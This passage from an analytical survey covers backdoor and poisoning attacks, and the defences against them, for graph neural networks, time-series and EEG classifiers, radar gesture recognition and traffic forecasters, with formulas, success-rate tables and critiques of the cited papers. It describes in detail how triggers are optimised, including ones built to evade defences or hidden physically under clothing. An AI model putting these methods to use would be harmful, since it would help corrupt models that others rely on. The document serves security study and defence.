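This last step is more effective than deleting the suspicious nodes. In one test with very light link removal, RIGBD found only 17.4% of the poisoned nodes, yet the attack success rate fell to 1.86%. Deleting those nodes and retraining normally left the rate at around 80%.

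The table gives attack success rates from Zhang and colleagues, who poisoned 160 nodes in PubMed and 565 in OGB-arxiv.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Link pruning | Outlier detection | RIGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, GTA | 93.1% | 28.1% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| PubMed, UGBA | 96.4% | 92.9% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| PubMed, DPGBA | 98.6% | 88.6% | 91.3% | 0.03% |
| OGB-arxiv, GTA | 75.3% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
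| OGB-arxiv, UGBA | 98.8% | 93.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| OGB-arxiv, DPGBA | 95.6% | 90.5% | 93.3% | 0.00% |

The pruning figures for GTA and UGBA match those of Dai and colleagues to two decimal places, even though the earlier experiments poisoned fewer nodes, so they were probably copied rather than measured again. On graphs with no backdoor, RIGBD lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

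The near-zero rates are lower than a clean model would produce. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on Cora without triggers, it still gave the target label to 34.7% of nodes with DPGBA triggers, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. These triggers are therefore partly adversarial examples. With RIGBD, the rate on Cora was 0.01%, which suggests that the model had learned to treat the trigger as evidence against the target label. If so, an attacker could perhaps make the model misclassify a genuine member of the target class by attaching a trigger to it, though the researchers did not test this.

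### A disputed result

Overlapping teams, mostly at Pennsylvania State University, wrote the UGBA, DPGBA and RIGBD papers. Other researchers who tested RIGBD got mixed results. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran four attacks on the four datasets and found an average success rate of 55.4% against RIGBD. Against their own defence, PRAETORIAN, the average was 0.55%.

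The next table covers the two datasets on which both teams poisoned the same number of nodes.

| Dataset and attack | RIGBD, original paper | RIGBD, rerun | PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGB-arxiv, GTA | 0.01% | 94.6% | 0.00% |
| OGB-arxiv, UGBA | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.05% |
| OGB-arxiv, DPGBA | 0.00% | 61.5% | 0.00% |
| Flickr, GTA | 0.00% | 44.7% | 0.00% |
| Flickr, UGBA | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
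| Flickr, DPGBA | 0.00% | 85.7% | 0.00% |

The number of poisoned nodes can't explain the gap. One possible cause is that RIGBD identifies the target label from a single node. If the highest-scoring node is clean, the defence trains the model against the wrong label and leaves the backdoor in place. Each rerun figure is an average of five runs, so 61.5% could be a mixture of complete successes and complete failures. Yang and colleagues may also have tuned the attacks more carefully than the rival defence.

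Pan and Chen (2026) got a result between the two. In *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, they found that RIGBD kept the success rate of attacks with added nodes below 15%. But it failed against SPEAR, because RIGBD exposes triggers by removing links, and SPEAR changes the target's own features without adding any links. SPEAR still succeeded more than 60% of the time on every dataset and more than 89% on most.

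### Newer defences

PRAETORIAN, published in May 2026, starts from the argument that a trigger must have enough influence to outweigh the target's real neighbours. The attacker can concentrate that influence in one or two powerful nodes, or spread it over several that work together. PRAETORIAN looks for both:

- The external-influence score measures how much the predictions for a node's neighbours change when the defender hides that node's features.
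- The internal-correlation score measures how easily an autoencoder can rebuild a node's hidden features from its surroundings. Trigger nodes tend to be easy to rebuild because they follow a pattern that recurs across the poisoned nodes.

PRAETORIAN combines the scores, removes the suspicious nodes and, like RIGBD, trains the new model against the target label. Both scores are necessary. On OGB-arxiv, GTA succeeded 96.0% of the time when the defence used only internal correlation, and UGBA succeeded 99.1% of the time when it used only external influence. With both scores, average clean accuracy was 0.62 percentage points below that of a model trained on clean data.

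The comparison with outlier detection and pruning is less fair because Yang and colleagues applied those two defences only during training, although both can also remove triggers when the model is in use.

Pan and Chen's defence, CoGBD, also dates from May 2026. It is meant to catch feature changes such as SPEAR's as well as added nodes. It relies on feature-based homophily, the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours:

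H(v) = sim( x(v), combined x(u) for all neighbours u of v )

On OGB-arxiv, H averaged about 0.83 for clean nodes, 0.71 for UGBA's targets, 0.53 for DPGBA's and 0.09 for SPEAR's. On Flickr, however, it averaged 0.31 for SPEAR's targets and 0.32 for clean nodes. That difference is too small to identify individual poisoned nodes, so CoGBD trains an autoencoder on each node and its neighbourhood and flags the nodes with large errors. When it retrains the model, it adjusts the weight of each suspicious node to limit the harm from false alarms.

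PRAETORIAN flags nodes that are easy to reconstruct, while CoGBD flags nodes that are hard to reconstruct. Both could be right, because their autoencoders learn different tasks. A trigger node can differ from its neighbours and still be predictable from them if the same unusual combination appears hundreds of times.

*Backdoor or Manipulation?*, by Feng, Ma and Dai (2025), instead uses a mixture of experts, a model with many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each node to a few of them. In a pilot test with 48 experts on OGB-arxiv, UGBA succeeded less than 20% of the time against about a fifth of the experts, but the router rarely used those experts.

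The full design, RGMoE, penalizes experts for relying on the same neighbours, so that some should ignore the trigger. It also trains the router to treat disagreement among the experts as a warning sign. The method is also meant to protect against attacks that only lower accuracy. It probably helps least when a target has only one or two real neighbours, because the experts have few alternatives to the trigger.

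### Triggers for an unknown training method

All these attacks develop their triggers on a stand-in model. UGBA and DPGBA work well even when the victim uses a different type of graph network, but Liu and Li (2025), in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, found that the attacks' success depends on how the victim trains the network. The victim may use supervised learning, which trains on labels; contrastive learning, which compares altered copies of the same graph; or prompt learning, which adapts an already trained network by adding a small learned input.

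On PubMed, the GTA, UGBA and DPGBA attacks succeeded about 88% to 93% of the time against one supervised network. Against a prompt-based model, the rates were 21.3%, 38.2% and 19.6%. That model had only 43.3% clean accuracy, so these results are weak evidence of how well the triggers would work against a more accurate one.

Liu and Li's attack, CP-GBA, starts with a small set of real neighbourhoods from the target class and adjusts them through prompt learning, on the theory that triggers trained this way will transfer as prompts do. It then attaches the best-matching trigger to each target. Liu and Li report higher success rates than earlier attacks across the three training methods, including with defences in place, so a defender can't count on an unusual training method for protection.

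### Attackers who know the defence

Pruning and outlier detection both failed against attacks designed to beat them. The RIGBD paper includes no test against an attacker who knew about RIGBD.

Yuan and colleagues did consider such an attacker. Their defence, E-SAGE, estimates how much each link contributes to a prediction and removes the most influential ones. Several triggers on one target can hide each other, because each makes the others seem less important. E-SAGE therefore removes one link at a time and recalculates the scores after each removal. Yuan and colleagues found that this also worked against a version of UGBA with two or three triggers per target.

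PRAETORIAN was tested against five attacks designed to evade it. One used a single trigger node and poisoned only nodes that already belonged to the target class, which weakens both scores, but it succeeded at most 18.1% of the time. Another added random noise to the triggers and poisoned more nodes. Its success rate could exceed 80%, but only with at least 80 poisoned nodes or very large triggers, and clean accuracy then fell by at least 10%. The other three, including one that optimized its triggers against the defence, almost always failed.

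These are the strongest tests of any defence discussed here, but PRAETORIAN's developers also designed the attacks used in them. UGBA had looked just as secure against pruning until Zhang and Dai checked the size of its features.

### What "unnoticeable" means

Each attack defines stealth as passing a particular test. UGBA requires every link in the trigger to have a similarity above T, and DPGBA requires the trigger's outlier score to be below a threshold. Zhang and Dai also report that DPGBA evaded several outlier detectors besides the one used in the main experiments.

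DPGBA's triggers still don't pass every reasonable test. DPGBA was trained to pass the outlier test, but in Pan and Chen's measurements on OGB-arxiv, its trigger nodes had an average feature-based homophily of 0.09, compared with about 0.83 for clean nodes. UGBA's trigger nodes, which were trained for homophily, scored 0.80 but had failed the outlier test.

Tests of what a trigger does are harder to evade than tests of how it looks, because a trigger that doesn't change the prediction is useless. Clean nodes with few links could cause false alarms, since losing one neighbour can also change their predictions. But on OGB-arxiv, RIGBD's score averaged 10.67 for poisoned nodes and at most 0.79 for clean nodes with one to three links.

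Some simpler checks might also work. Each feature in Cora records whether a paper contains a certain word, so it has only two possible values. The published formulas for UGBA and DPGBA force the trigger's links to be present or absent but let its features take any value. A trigger node could then have a feature value of 0.37, which a check of the data format would catch unless the attacker rounded the values. None of these papers included a test in which people looked for the triggers. A platform's staff would also have information that the datasets lack, such as when each account was created.

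### Who can add nodes and labels

Yuan and colleagues point out that creating fake accounts is easier than taking over someone else's. Whether the new accounts can link to the target depends on the network. Anyone can usually follow a public account, but a friendship needs the other person's consent. On Flickr, an attacker could create links by uploading images with the same location as the target. In a citation network, they would have to publish papers that cite the target, and 565 triggers of three nodes each would require 1,695 papers. Each paper would also need real text that produces the features the generator chose, and the experiments don't show that such text exists.

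The owner of the target node might notice the new links, but this isn't a problem for an attacker who owns the target, such as a spammer who wants a model to classify their own account as harmless.

Controlling labels may be harder than adding nodes. Dai and colleagues suggest that attackers could file false reports on networks that use reports to label malicious accounts. But a report can only mark an account as malicious, and platforms rarely let users certify one as harmless, so false reports are more useful for getting honest accounts blocked than for hiding spam. Attackers may be able to choose the labels of nodes they create, but UGBA's selection of typical nodes assumes that they can also relabel other people's nodes.

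## Triggers in time-series and sensor classification

A time-series classifier may label a window of very few measurements. ECG5000, a public set of heartbeats, has 140 readings per beat, while image models commonly take 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels changes 300 of those values, about 0.2%. The same share of a heartbeat is less than a third of one reading. An attacker therefore has to alter a conspicuous part of the series or make small changes along all of it.

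Early attacks used simple shapes as triggers. According to *BadTime* (2025), BackTransfer was one of the first and used a triangular wave. In *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) present TimeTrojan, which instead searches for a trigger that balances several goals. They report a 100% attack success rate in most of their tests on six classifiers and six datasets, with no loss of clean accuracy.

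*Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a team that partly overlaps with the original one, retested the attack. Its average success rate ranged from 89.5% to 100% across three datasets, but on one of them a convolutional network's clean accuracy fell from 82.0% to 52.5%. The tested version uses a genetic algorithm, which combines candidate triggers to produce better ones, and it took 34 hours to generate triggers for 352 recordings of arm gestures.

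### A different trigger for each series

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, replace the slow search with a generator, a small network that reads a series and produces a trigger of the same length. The generator's training minimizes

L( f( x + clip(g(x)) ), y )

where x is the series, g is the generator, f is the classifier, y is the target label and L measures how far the classifier's answer is from y. The clip limits the change to any reading to 10% of the series' range. If a heart trace runs from −3 to 2, no reading can move by more than 0.5.

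They say the method draws on generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a detector, as the DPGBA attack on graphs does. The published procedure has no detector and no term for realism, so only clipping helps hide the trigger. Clipping limits the size of the changes but doesn't make them look natural.

The generator and the classifier train in turn:

1. The classifier trains on clean data for 20 passes, so that the generator has something sensible to work against.
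2. The attacker picks 10% of the training series at random.
3. In each later pass, the generator learns to push those series towards the target label and then makes new triggers for them. The classifier trains on the triggered series, with the target label, and on the clean ones.
4. Training continues for up to 500 passes and stops early once success and clean accuracy are at their best on separate data.

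The attacker can then release the finished classifier, or release only the poisoned series and let a victim train a new one. Jiang and colleagues tested both cases on 13 datasets, including heartbeats, gestures, household electricity use and network traffic, with three types of network. Averaging their 39 results for each attack gives:

| Trigger | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Highest and lowest values alternating over 5% of the readings, at the start | 52% |
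| Imitation power-line hum along the whole series | 74% |
| Generated trigger, attacker only poisons the data | 82% |
| Generated trigger, attacker supplies the classifier | 99% |

The 52% may mean almost nothing, because eight of the datasets have only two classes. A clean model could score around 50% on those if the test includes series from the target class.

The hum was slightly ahead of the generated trigger in two of the 39 tests, although the paper states that the generated trigger did better in every test, even when the attacker could only poison data. The hum also requires no generator. Clean accuracy fell by about 2.4 percentage points when the attacker supplied the classifier and by about five when the victim trained it.

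Jiang and colleagues support their claim of stealth with plots and a measurement showing that the typical change to a reading was 2.1% of the series' range. They describe the triggered series as undetectable by human inspectors, but they did not ask anyone to look for the triggers, and they did not run an anomaly detector. An average also doesn't show where a change falls. A cardiologist might care more about a small bump in the flat stretch before a heartbeat's main spike than about a larger change at its peak.

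They did test three defences that modify the model, including fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse. None cut the success rate of the generated triggers by ten percentage points or more. Huang and colleagues later tested fine-pruning on the same collection of arm gestures and found that it reduced the generator attack's success rate from 99.0% to 55.4%, compared with a drop of 3.7 points in the original paper. It also reduced clean accuracy from 73.6% to 55.5%. The two teams used different networks and poisoning rates, so the retest is not an exact replication, but the attack's resistance to pruning clearly depends on the set-up.

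### Frequencies the classifier relies on

Huang and colleagues' own attack, FreqBack, starts by measuring which frequencies matter to a particular classifier, much as Zhang and colleagues did for ripples in spectrograms. For each frequency k, they calculate

S(k) = average of [ L( f(x + λU(k)), y ) − L( f(x), y ) ]

where U(k) is a wave of that frequency, λ sets its strength and y is now the correct label. A high S(k) means that a little of that wave causes a lot of error.

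Recurrent networks turned out to be most sensitive to slow waves, while convolutional and attention networks responded more to medium and fast ones. Earlier triggers often put their energy elsewhere. FreqBack therefore adjusts the trigger's frequency content p to minimize

L( f(x + wave(p)), target ) + α ‖S − p‖² + β · size of the trigger

The second term pulls the trigger towards the sensitive frequencies, and the third keeps it small. The attacker retrains the classifier on the triggered series, measures the frequencies again and repeats.

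Across eight datasets, FreqBack's success rate, averaged over five networks, was 97.1% to 100% when every triggered series had the same target label. The rate for Jiang and colleagues' generator was 89.6% to 100%. In a harder test that gave each series a random target, FreqBack's rate was 91.1% to 99.0%, compared with 11.8% to 78.5% for the generator. Clean accuracy usually fell by less than three points. FreqBack took 19 seconds to make triggers for the 352 gestures that had taken TimeTrojan 34 hours.

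These results are for an attacker who runs the training and puts triggers in half of the data. Huang and colleagues call this an ideal scenario for the attacker.

Their explanation for the attack's strength is less convincing than its success rates. When they removed the term that steers the trigger towards sensitive frequencies, average success over seven datasets fell by only 0.6 percentage points, and on three of the seven it rose. Much of the strength may come from optimizing a new trigger for each test series against the final model. As with GTA's graph triggers, some of these may really be adversarial examples, and the paper does not report how often they fool a clean model. Jiang and colleagues do not report this for their generator either.

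After fine-pruning, FreqBack still succeeded 59.0% to 94.8% of the time with a single target label. Huang and colleagues also added the frequency measurements to Neural Cleanse to help reconstruct the trigger. This version identified the target label more often, but retraining to remove the backdoor frequently left the success rate above 90%, and in one case lowered clean accuracy by more than 50 points.

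### A finished model and no training data

An attacker may have a trained classifier but none of its training data, since data such as hospital recordings are often private even when the model is not. *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes substitute data from an unrelated public dataset. It stretches or shortens each series to fit the model's input length, then adds adversarial noise to copies of it until the model has assigned copies to every possible class. The resulting series need not resemble the original training data.

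Training then minimizes

average of ‖ f′(x) − f(x) ‖² + λ · L( f′(T(x)), target )

Here f is the original model, f′ is the altered one, x is a substitute series and T(x) is the same series with the trigger. The first term keeps the altered model's outputs close to the original's, and the second plants the backdoor. The attacker also freezes the batch-normalization layers, which rescale values using averages stored from the original data. Without this step, the attack's success rate against one network on ECG5000 fell from 100% to 19.6%.

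The method's best results came from that network, where a fixed patch trigger succeeded on every triggered heartbeat and lowered clean accuracy only from 94.2% to 93.9%. Over eight datasets and four networks, the fixed patch averaged 86.3% success, and clean accuracy fell from 81.8% to 73.9%. A randomly placed patch reached 90.3% success, but clean accuracy fell to 67.0%. Power-line hum had the lowest success rate, about 67%. This reverses the order that Jiang and colleagues found with the same kinds of trigger, so their conclusion that fixed patterns hardly work on time series was too broad.

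The averages also include models that seem to give every input the target label. On a set of earthquake readings, all four networks scored 100% attack success and 74.8% clean accuracy with the fixed patch. The published rates imply that 104 of the 139 test series had the target label, so a model that always gave that label would get the same scores. On another dataset, with five classes, one network had 100% attack success and 19.5% clean accuracy with every trigger tested. Such a model gives the target label without a trigger, and its owner would soon discard it.

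Dong, Sun and colleagues pick out the 5% of series that produce the strongest response in the network's later layers. To remove the backdoor, they train the model to unlearn those series while training it normally on the rest. On ECG5000, the attack's average success rate fell from 74.9% to 15.1% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On a small set of coffee measurements, it fell from 76.9% to 29.5%, but clean accuracy dropped from 83.9% to 54.2%. The defence also needs some triggered series to unlearn. An attacker who uses TrojanTime never touches the owner's data, so the owner would have to catch an attack in progress to get any.

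### Getting the trigger past the sensor

In all these experiments, the researchers edited stored readings. The generator and FreqBack both work on a complete series, so a real attacker would need access to the recording after the sensor finishes and before it reaches the model. Malware on a phone or in a hospital database could provide that access. But someone who can alter a patient's heart trace can also replace it with another patient's, which requires no backdoor. Small triggers are mainly useful when somebody will compare or inspect the recording.

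Poisoned readings can also enter training as synthetic data. *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih, 2026) uses a generative model to produce backdoored motion-sensor data and reports a successful attack at a 10% injection rate. Generating poisoned data makes it easier to supply, but leaves open how a wristband would record the trigger once the model is in use.

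An attacker without access to the files could interfere with the sensor while it measures. *IS WARS* describes real-world experiments on systems that recognize people's activities from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals. Interference from other radio protocols, such as ZigBee and Bluetooth, distorted the measurements enough to cause false results. The attack needs no backdoor, but it shows that interference sent through the air can reach this kind of model.

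An attacker can also leave the sensor alone and change the body or scene in front of it. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition* (2024), the models classify the movements of a person's joints, and the trigger is an action that the person performs.

### Pulses in brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp. Brain–computer interfaces classify these signals so that people can, for example, spell words or steer a wheelchair without moving. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, chose a trigger that resembles ordinary electrical interference, a train of short, regular pulses:

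pulse(t) = a during the first d · T seconds of each period, and 0 for the rest

Their main tests used a period T of 0.2 seconds and a duty cycle d of 10%, which gives five 20-millisecond pulses a second. EEG software usually filters out frequencies that the task does not need, but this pulse train has energy at 5, 10, 15 Hz and so on, so a filter that keeps 1 to 40 Hz leaves much of it in place. The same filter would remove power-line hum at 50 or 60 Hz, which Jiang and colleagues imitated in their trigger.

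The researchers added pulses to one person's recordings, gave those recordings the target label and mixed them with clean training recordings from other people. The poisoned set was about a tenth the size of the clean set. They tested on people who were in neither set. The table shows results for the strongest pulses on EEGNet, a compact network designed for EEG. Pulse height is relative to the signal's standard deviation.

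| Task | Pulse height | Clean accuracy | Attack success, clean model | Attack success, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting that a speller chose the wrong letter | 30% | 65.3% | 8.9% | 90.8% |
| Telling imagined hand movement from foot movement | 150% | 62.1% | 5.0% | 86.6% |
| Detecting that the user saw a target image | 1% | 66.5% | 0.7% | 98.4% |

Unlike the tests of generated triggers, this experiment includes a control on a clean model, which shows that the backdoor causes nearly all of the effect. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean data was within a point of the clean model's in each case. Both accuracies were low for tasks with two possible answers, so users would already expect frequent mistakes.

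Pulse height varied widely between tasks. In the imagined-movement task, the strongest pulses were larger than the signal's normal variation, so they were hardly subtle. In the image task, pulses of only 0.1% were too weak for EEGNet to learn. They succeeded 5.8% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by about ten points, presumably because the poisoned recordings were then little more than mislabelled examples.

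Meng and colleagues shifted the pulses by a random amount in each poisoned recording so that the trigger would not depend on its position, and the backdoor still worked when the timing varied. The pulse heights also did not have to match those in training when the attack was used. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) calls this the most practical attack on brain–computer interfaces so far.

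Re-referencing is a bigger obstacle. EEG software often subtracts the average of all channels from each one, which cancels a pulse that appears equally in all of them. If the pulse reaches only 3 of 32 channels, the average contains 3/32 of it, and subtracting that leaves about 91% of the pulse in those three. Limiting the pulses to a random subset of channels often worked as well as using all of them, but for one network on the image task, success fell from 98.7% with all channels to 57.3% with a tenth of them. Interference from a nearby device would probably reach many electrodes at once, so the attacker may not be able to choose which channels it affects.

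Meng and colleagues say an attacker could insert these pulses during measurement. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that electrodes would record the pulses as intended. Like the other attacks, theirs edited stored readings, using software to add the pulses. They left a hardware version and defences to future work.

### An aluminium plate in front of a radar

In *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, Bi, Singha and colleagues (2025) measured their trigger with a real sensor. Their system uses radar to recognize six hand gestures, such as a push or a swipe. The radar sends out radio waves and turns the reflections from each gesture into 32 maps of distance and angle. The trigger is a thin square of aluminium, 2 or 4 inches across, worn on the body. Metal reflects radar strongly, so the square changes the maps without any electronics or access to the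 computer.

The attackers first estimate which of the 32 maps matter most to a stand-in model by comparing its output with and without each one. They then simulate reflections from a three-dimensional model of the body to find where the plate would most affect what the network detects. The best position changes as the hand moves, so they choose a compromise. In the poisoned examples, maps recorded with the plate replace eight of the originals.

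Three people performed the gestures in a dormitory hallway to provide the training data. The attack took place in a classroom, a more demanding test because the furniture and walls there reflect radar differently.

| Version of the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Chosen maps and chosen position | 84% |
| The same, with the plate hidden under clothing | 82% |
| Chosen maps, plate in a poor position such as the leg | 66% |
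| First eight maps, chosen position | 57% |
| Neither chosen | 48% |

The result under clothing matters most for stealth, because a person in the room would see nothing unusual. Both plate sizes worked about equally well. It was harder to make the model confuse dissimilar gestures. The attack made the model read a push as a pull about 84% of the time or more, but as a swipe to the right only a little over 60% of the time.

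The attack is less practical at the training stage. The main results use an injection rate of 40%, and the paper does not specify whether that is a share of all the training data or only of the targeted gesture. Either would be a lot for an attacker who is supposed to contribute a small part of a shared dataset. Accuracy on clean gestures also fell from 99.4% in the original system to about 95% for the push-to-pull attack and 90% for the left-to-right one, and the operator could well notice the drop.

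Bi and colleagues also don't report how a clean model classifies gestures made with the plate in the classroom. The new room and the extra reflection might cause some errors even without the backdoor. They don't test for accidental activation either. They point out that an attacker could use a metal credit card instead of the plate, which suggests that an innocent person's phone, keys or belt buckle might sometimes set off the backdoor.

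They propose two main defences but test neither. One is a detector trained to recognize the reflection of a metal plate from different angles and distances. The other adds gestures performed by people wearing a plate to the training data, with the correct labels, so that the model learns to ignore the metal. The second needs no alarm or human check during use, but the defender has to guess what object the attacker will wear. A camera would help against a plate taped to the outside of a shirt, but not against one underneath.

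## Forecasts that follow an attacker's pattern

In BackTime, Lin and colleagues' attack on forecasting models, the attacker picks a short pattern, such as a cone-shaped rise and fall, and trains the model to predict it whenever recent readings contain the trigger. A traffic-light system that relies on such a model might respond to a build-up of cars that never happens.

The attacker has less information in forecasting than in classification, where a generated trigger can depend on the whole series. A live forecasting system receives each reading as soon as the sensor takes it, so the attacker must choose a false reading before seeing the true one.

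To plant the backdoor, BackTime overwrites two neighbouring stretches of the training record. If r is the last untouched reading, then

trigger readings = r + g

following readings = r + p

where g is a short list of offsets that forms the trigger and p is the attacker's pattern. Both stretches stay in the record, where someone could notice them, so Lin and colleagues limit the offsets to 0.2 standard deviations for the trigger and 0.4 for the pattern. This also limits the damage, because a forecast within 0.4 standard deviations of a recent reading shows a modest bump rather than a traffic jam.

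### One record, many windows

In the main experiments, the training windows overlap, and each has 12 readings of history followed by 12 to predict. The trigger is 4 readings long and the pattern is 7. For example, the trigger could occupy readings 21 to 24 and the pattern readings 25 to 31.

| First reading to predict | Trigger readings in the history | Pattern readings still to predict |
|---|---|---|
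| 24 | 3 of 4 | 7 of 7 |
| 25 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 7 |
| 26 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 7 |
| 31 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 7 |
| 32 or 33 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 7 |
| 34 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 7 |

Only the window that starts predicting at reading 25 has the whole trigger in its past and the whole pattern in its future. If the window starts predicting one step earlier, the last trigger reading is still in its future, and if it starts one step later, the pattern has already begun. When BackTime optimizes the trigger, it ignores windows that lack part of the trigger and weights the others by the share of the pattern still to come. The nine windows that contain the whole trigger therefore count together as much as four complete examples.

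Lin and colleagues poison 3% of the moments and 30% of the channels. These rates understate the change, because the attack overwrites a stretch of 11 readings in each targeted channel for every chosen moment. If none of these stretches overlapped, the attack would alter about a third of the readings in the targeted channels, or about 10% of the whole table.

### Choosing the moments and the trigger

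Lin and colleagues sorted moments in a time series by how badly a clean model predicted them and divided them into ten groups. They poisoned one group at a time with the same weak trigger and trained a new model each time. The attack worked best on the moments that the clean model had predicted worst, so BackTime poisons those. The normal readings at those moments probably give the model little information about what comes next, so the trigger has more influence on the forecast.

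The attacker can target any channels. A trigger that works on one road sensor will probably work on others with similar traffic, and BackTime uses a graph to exploit this. It takes each sensor's entire history, keeps only the slow trends and cycles, and passes them through a small neural network. The more similar the results for two sensors, the stronger the link between them. A graph neural network then combines the latest readings from linked sensors to produce g.

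Without a firm limit, the generator kept making g larger, presumably because big jumps are easy for a forecaster to learn. BackTime therefore caps the offsets. It also penalizes triggers whose offsets do not sum to roughly zero, so that the triggers fluctuate like ordinary sensor noise.

Training the generator puts one optimization inside another:

choose g to minimize Σ β · ‖ f*(history with trigger) − attacker's curve ‖²

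where f* is the forecaster that results from training on the record poisoned with g, and β is the window's weight. An exact solution would require training a new forecaster after every adjustment to the generator. BackTime instead trains a stand-in forecaster on clean data until it works reasonably well, then updates the stand-in and the generator in turn. The victim can train a different type of forecaster on the finished record.

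### How closely the forecasts followed the pattern

Two distances replace clean accuracy and the attack success rate. Clean error is the average distance between the forecast and the actual values when the input has no trigger. Pattern error is the average distance between a triggered forecast and the attacker's pattern, so a low value means a successful attack.

The table shows averages over three forecasters, in each dataset's own units. The PEMS datasets contain traffic readings from California highways, and ETTm1 contains readings from electricity transformers in China.

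| Dataset | Clean error, normal model | Clean error, BackTime | Distance from pattern, normal model without trigger | Pattern error, fixed random trigger | Pattern error, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 34.69 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 23.76 | 15.49 |
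| ETTm1 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 |

BackTime brought forecasts much closer to the attacker's pattern, with little or no loss of normal accuracy. On four of the five datasets, however, a fixed random trigger reduced the distance to the pattern by at least three quarters as much, so the trigger generator often adds less than you would expect from such a complex component.

The comparison also lacks a control, because the normal model's distance comes from inputs without the trigger. The trigger holds the last four readings close to r, and the pattern stays close to r too. A model with no backdoor might respond to the trigger with a nearly flat forecast, which would already be closer to the pattern. Lin and colleagues did run a clean model on triggered data when they chose which moments to poison, but they do not report this in the main results.

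Their evidence of stealth also depends on the dataset. Two anomaly detectors ranked altered moments as more suspicious than clean ones 50% to 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When *BadTime* repeated the test with the same detectors on three sets of readings from electrical transformers, they did so 60% to 80% of the time.

### Forecasts of up to 720 steps

*BadTime* also presents its own attack on forecasts of 96 to 720 steps. With hourly readings, 720 steps cover 30 days. A short trigger's effect tends to fade over such a long forecast, and the few poisoned readings are easily lost among thousands of clean ones. The attacker here trains the victim's model and can change the training procedure as well as the data.

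An attacker can change one channel's forecast by placing the trigger in other channels. A graph network scores how strongly each channel influences the target channel, and the attack puts pieces of the trigger in the highest-scoring ones. It times each piece by the delay at which that channel's past readings correlate best with the target's later readings. For example, if temperature affects electricity demand several hours later, the false temperatures should come several hours before the false demand.

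During training, the loss has three separate parts:

loss = a · L(clean windows) + b · L(target channel with trigger) + c · L(other channels with trigger)

Averaging each part separately keeps the few poisoned readings from being outweighed by the rest. The last part trains the model to forecast the other channels correctly even when the trigger is present.

The next table gives pattern errors for one forecaster on hourly transformer readings, on a different scale from the traffic figures.

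| Steps forecast | Normal model without trigger | BackTime | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 192 | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
| 336 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
| 720 | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

Across seven datasets and six forecasters, BadTime's average pattern error on 96-step forecasts was 57% lower than BackTime's, and clean error rose by only 0.7%. The pattern fills just over half of each forecast, and the score compares the rest with the true readings, so even a perfect attack would have some error. BackTime was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for an attacker who only poisons data. As in the BackTime experiments, the normal model's figures come from inputs without the trigger.

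The paper's claim that the graph network identifies influential channels is doubtful. Its evidence is that choosing the trigger channels at random weakened the attack more than any other change. But the paper describes no step that trains this network. The network's picks usually include the target channel, whereas a random choice of two channels out of seven misses it 71% of the time. That alone might largely explain why random selection weakened the attack.

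In the main tests, the attacker changes 14 consecutive readings in each of two channels. If the data is hourly, someone tampering with a smart meter would have to falsify its readings for 14 hours, during which an engineer could compare the meter with another instrument.

*BadTime* measures a defence by how far it moves the pattern error back towards that of a normal model. Fine-tuning on 5% of the training data removed 18% to 52% of the backdoor's effect, depending on the dataset, while fine-tuning on 50% removed 86% to 95%. Pruning alone removed at most 34%. Clean error stayed close to normal in every case, so the owner could not use it to tell whether the backdoor was gone.

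### A delay between trigger and effect

BackTime and BadTime both start the pattern at the beginning of the forecast. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker choose a later start, with a different delay for each channel. In the paper's example, an attacker inserts a trigger at 6 p.m. to make the model falsely forecast congestion on side roads at 6:30, on the main highway at 7, and on the streets around metro stations well after rush hour.

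The trigger has to tell the model when the pattern should begin. The generator therefore receives a weight for each step d of the forecast, proportional to

exp( −(d − Δ)² / 2σ² )

where Δ is the chosen delay and σ sets the width of the peak. The weights are highest at the intended start, and the generator learns to make different triggers for different delays. When the researchers removed this guidance from one version of the attack, its pattern error on highway traffic rose from 16.94 to 30.64.

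A delay also allows more than one complete window. If the pattern starts five steps after the trigger, six window positions have the whole trigger in their past and the whole pattern in their future.

The experiments cover much shorter delays than the rush-hour scenario. Each forecast has 12 steps and the attacker's pattern takes up seven, so the pattern can start at most five steps late, or 25 minutes with five-minute traffic readings.

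On PEMS08, the two versions of the attack had average pattern errors of 17.8 and 17.5, compared with 25.1 for BackTime. Errors were about the same in the parts of the forecast that the attacker wanted to leave unchanged. But the test favours the new method, because Liu and colleagues trained each BackTime model for a single delay and then apparently tested it on data with randomly chosen delays. They also give no pattern errors for a clean model, so it is unclear how much of the match with the attacker's pattern comes from the backdoor.

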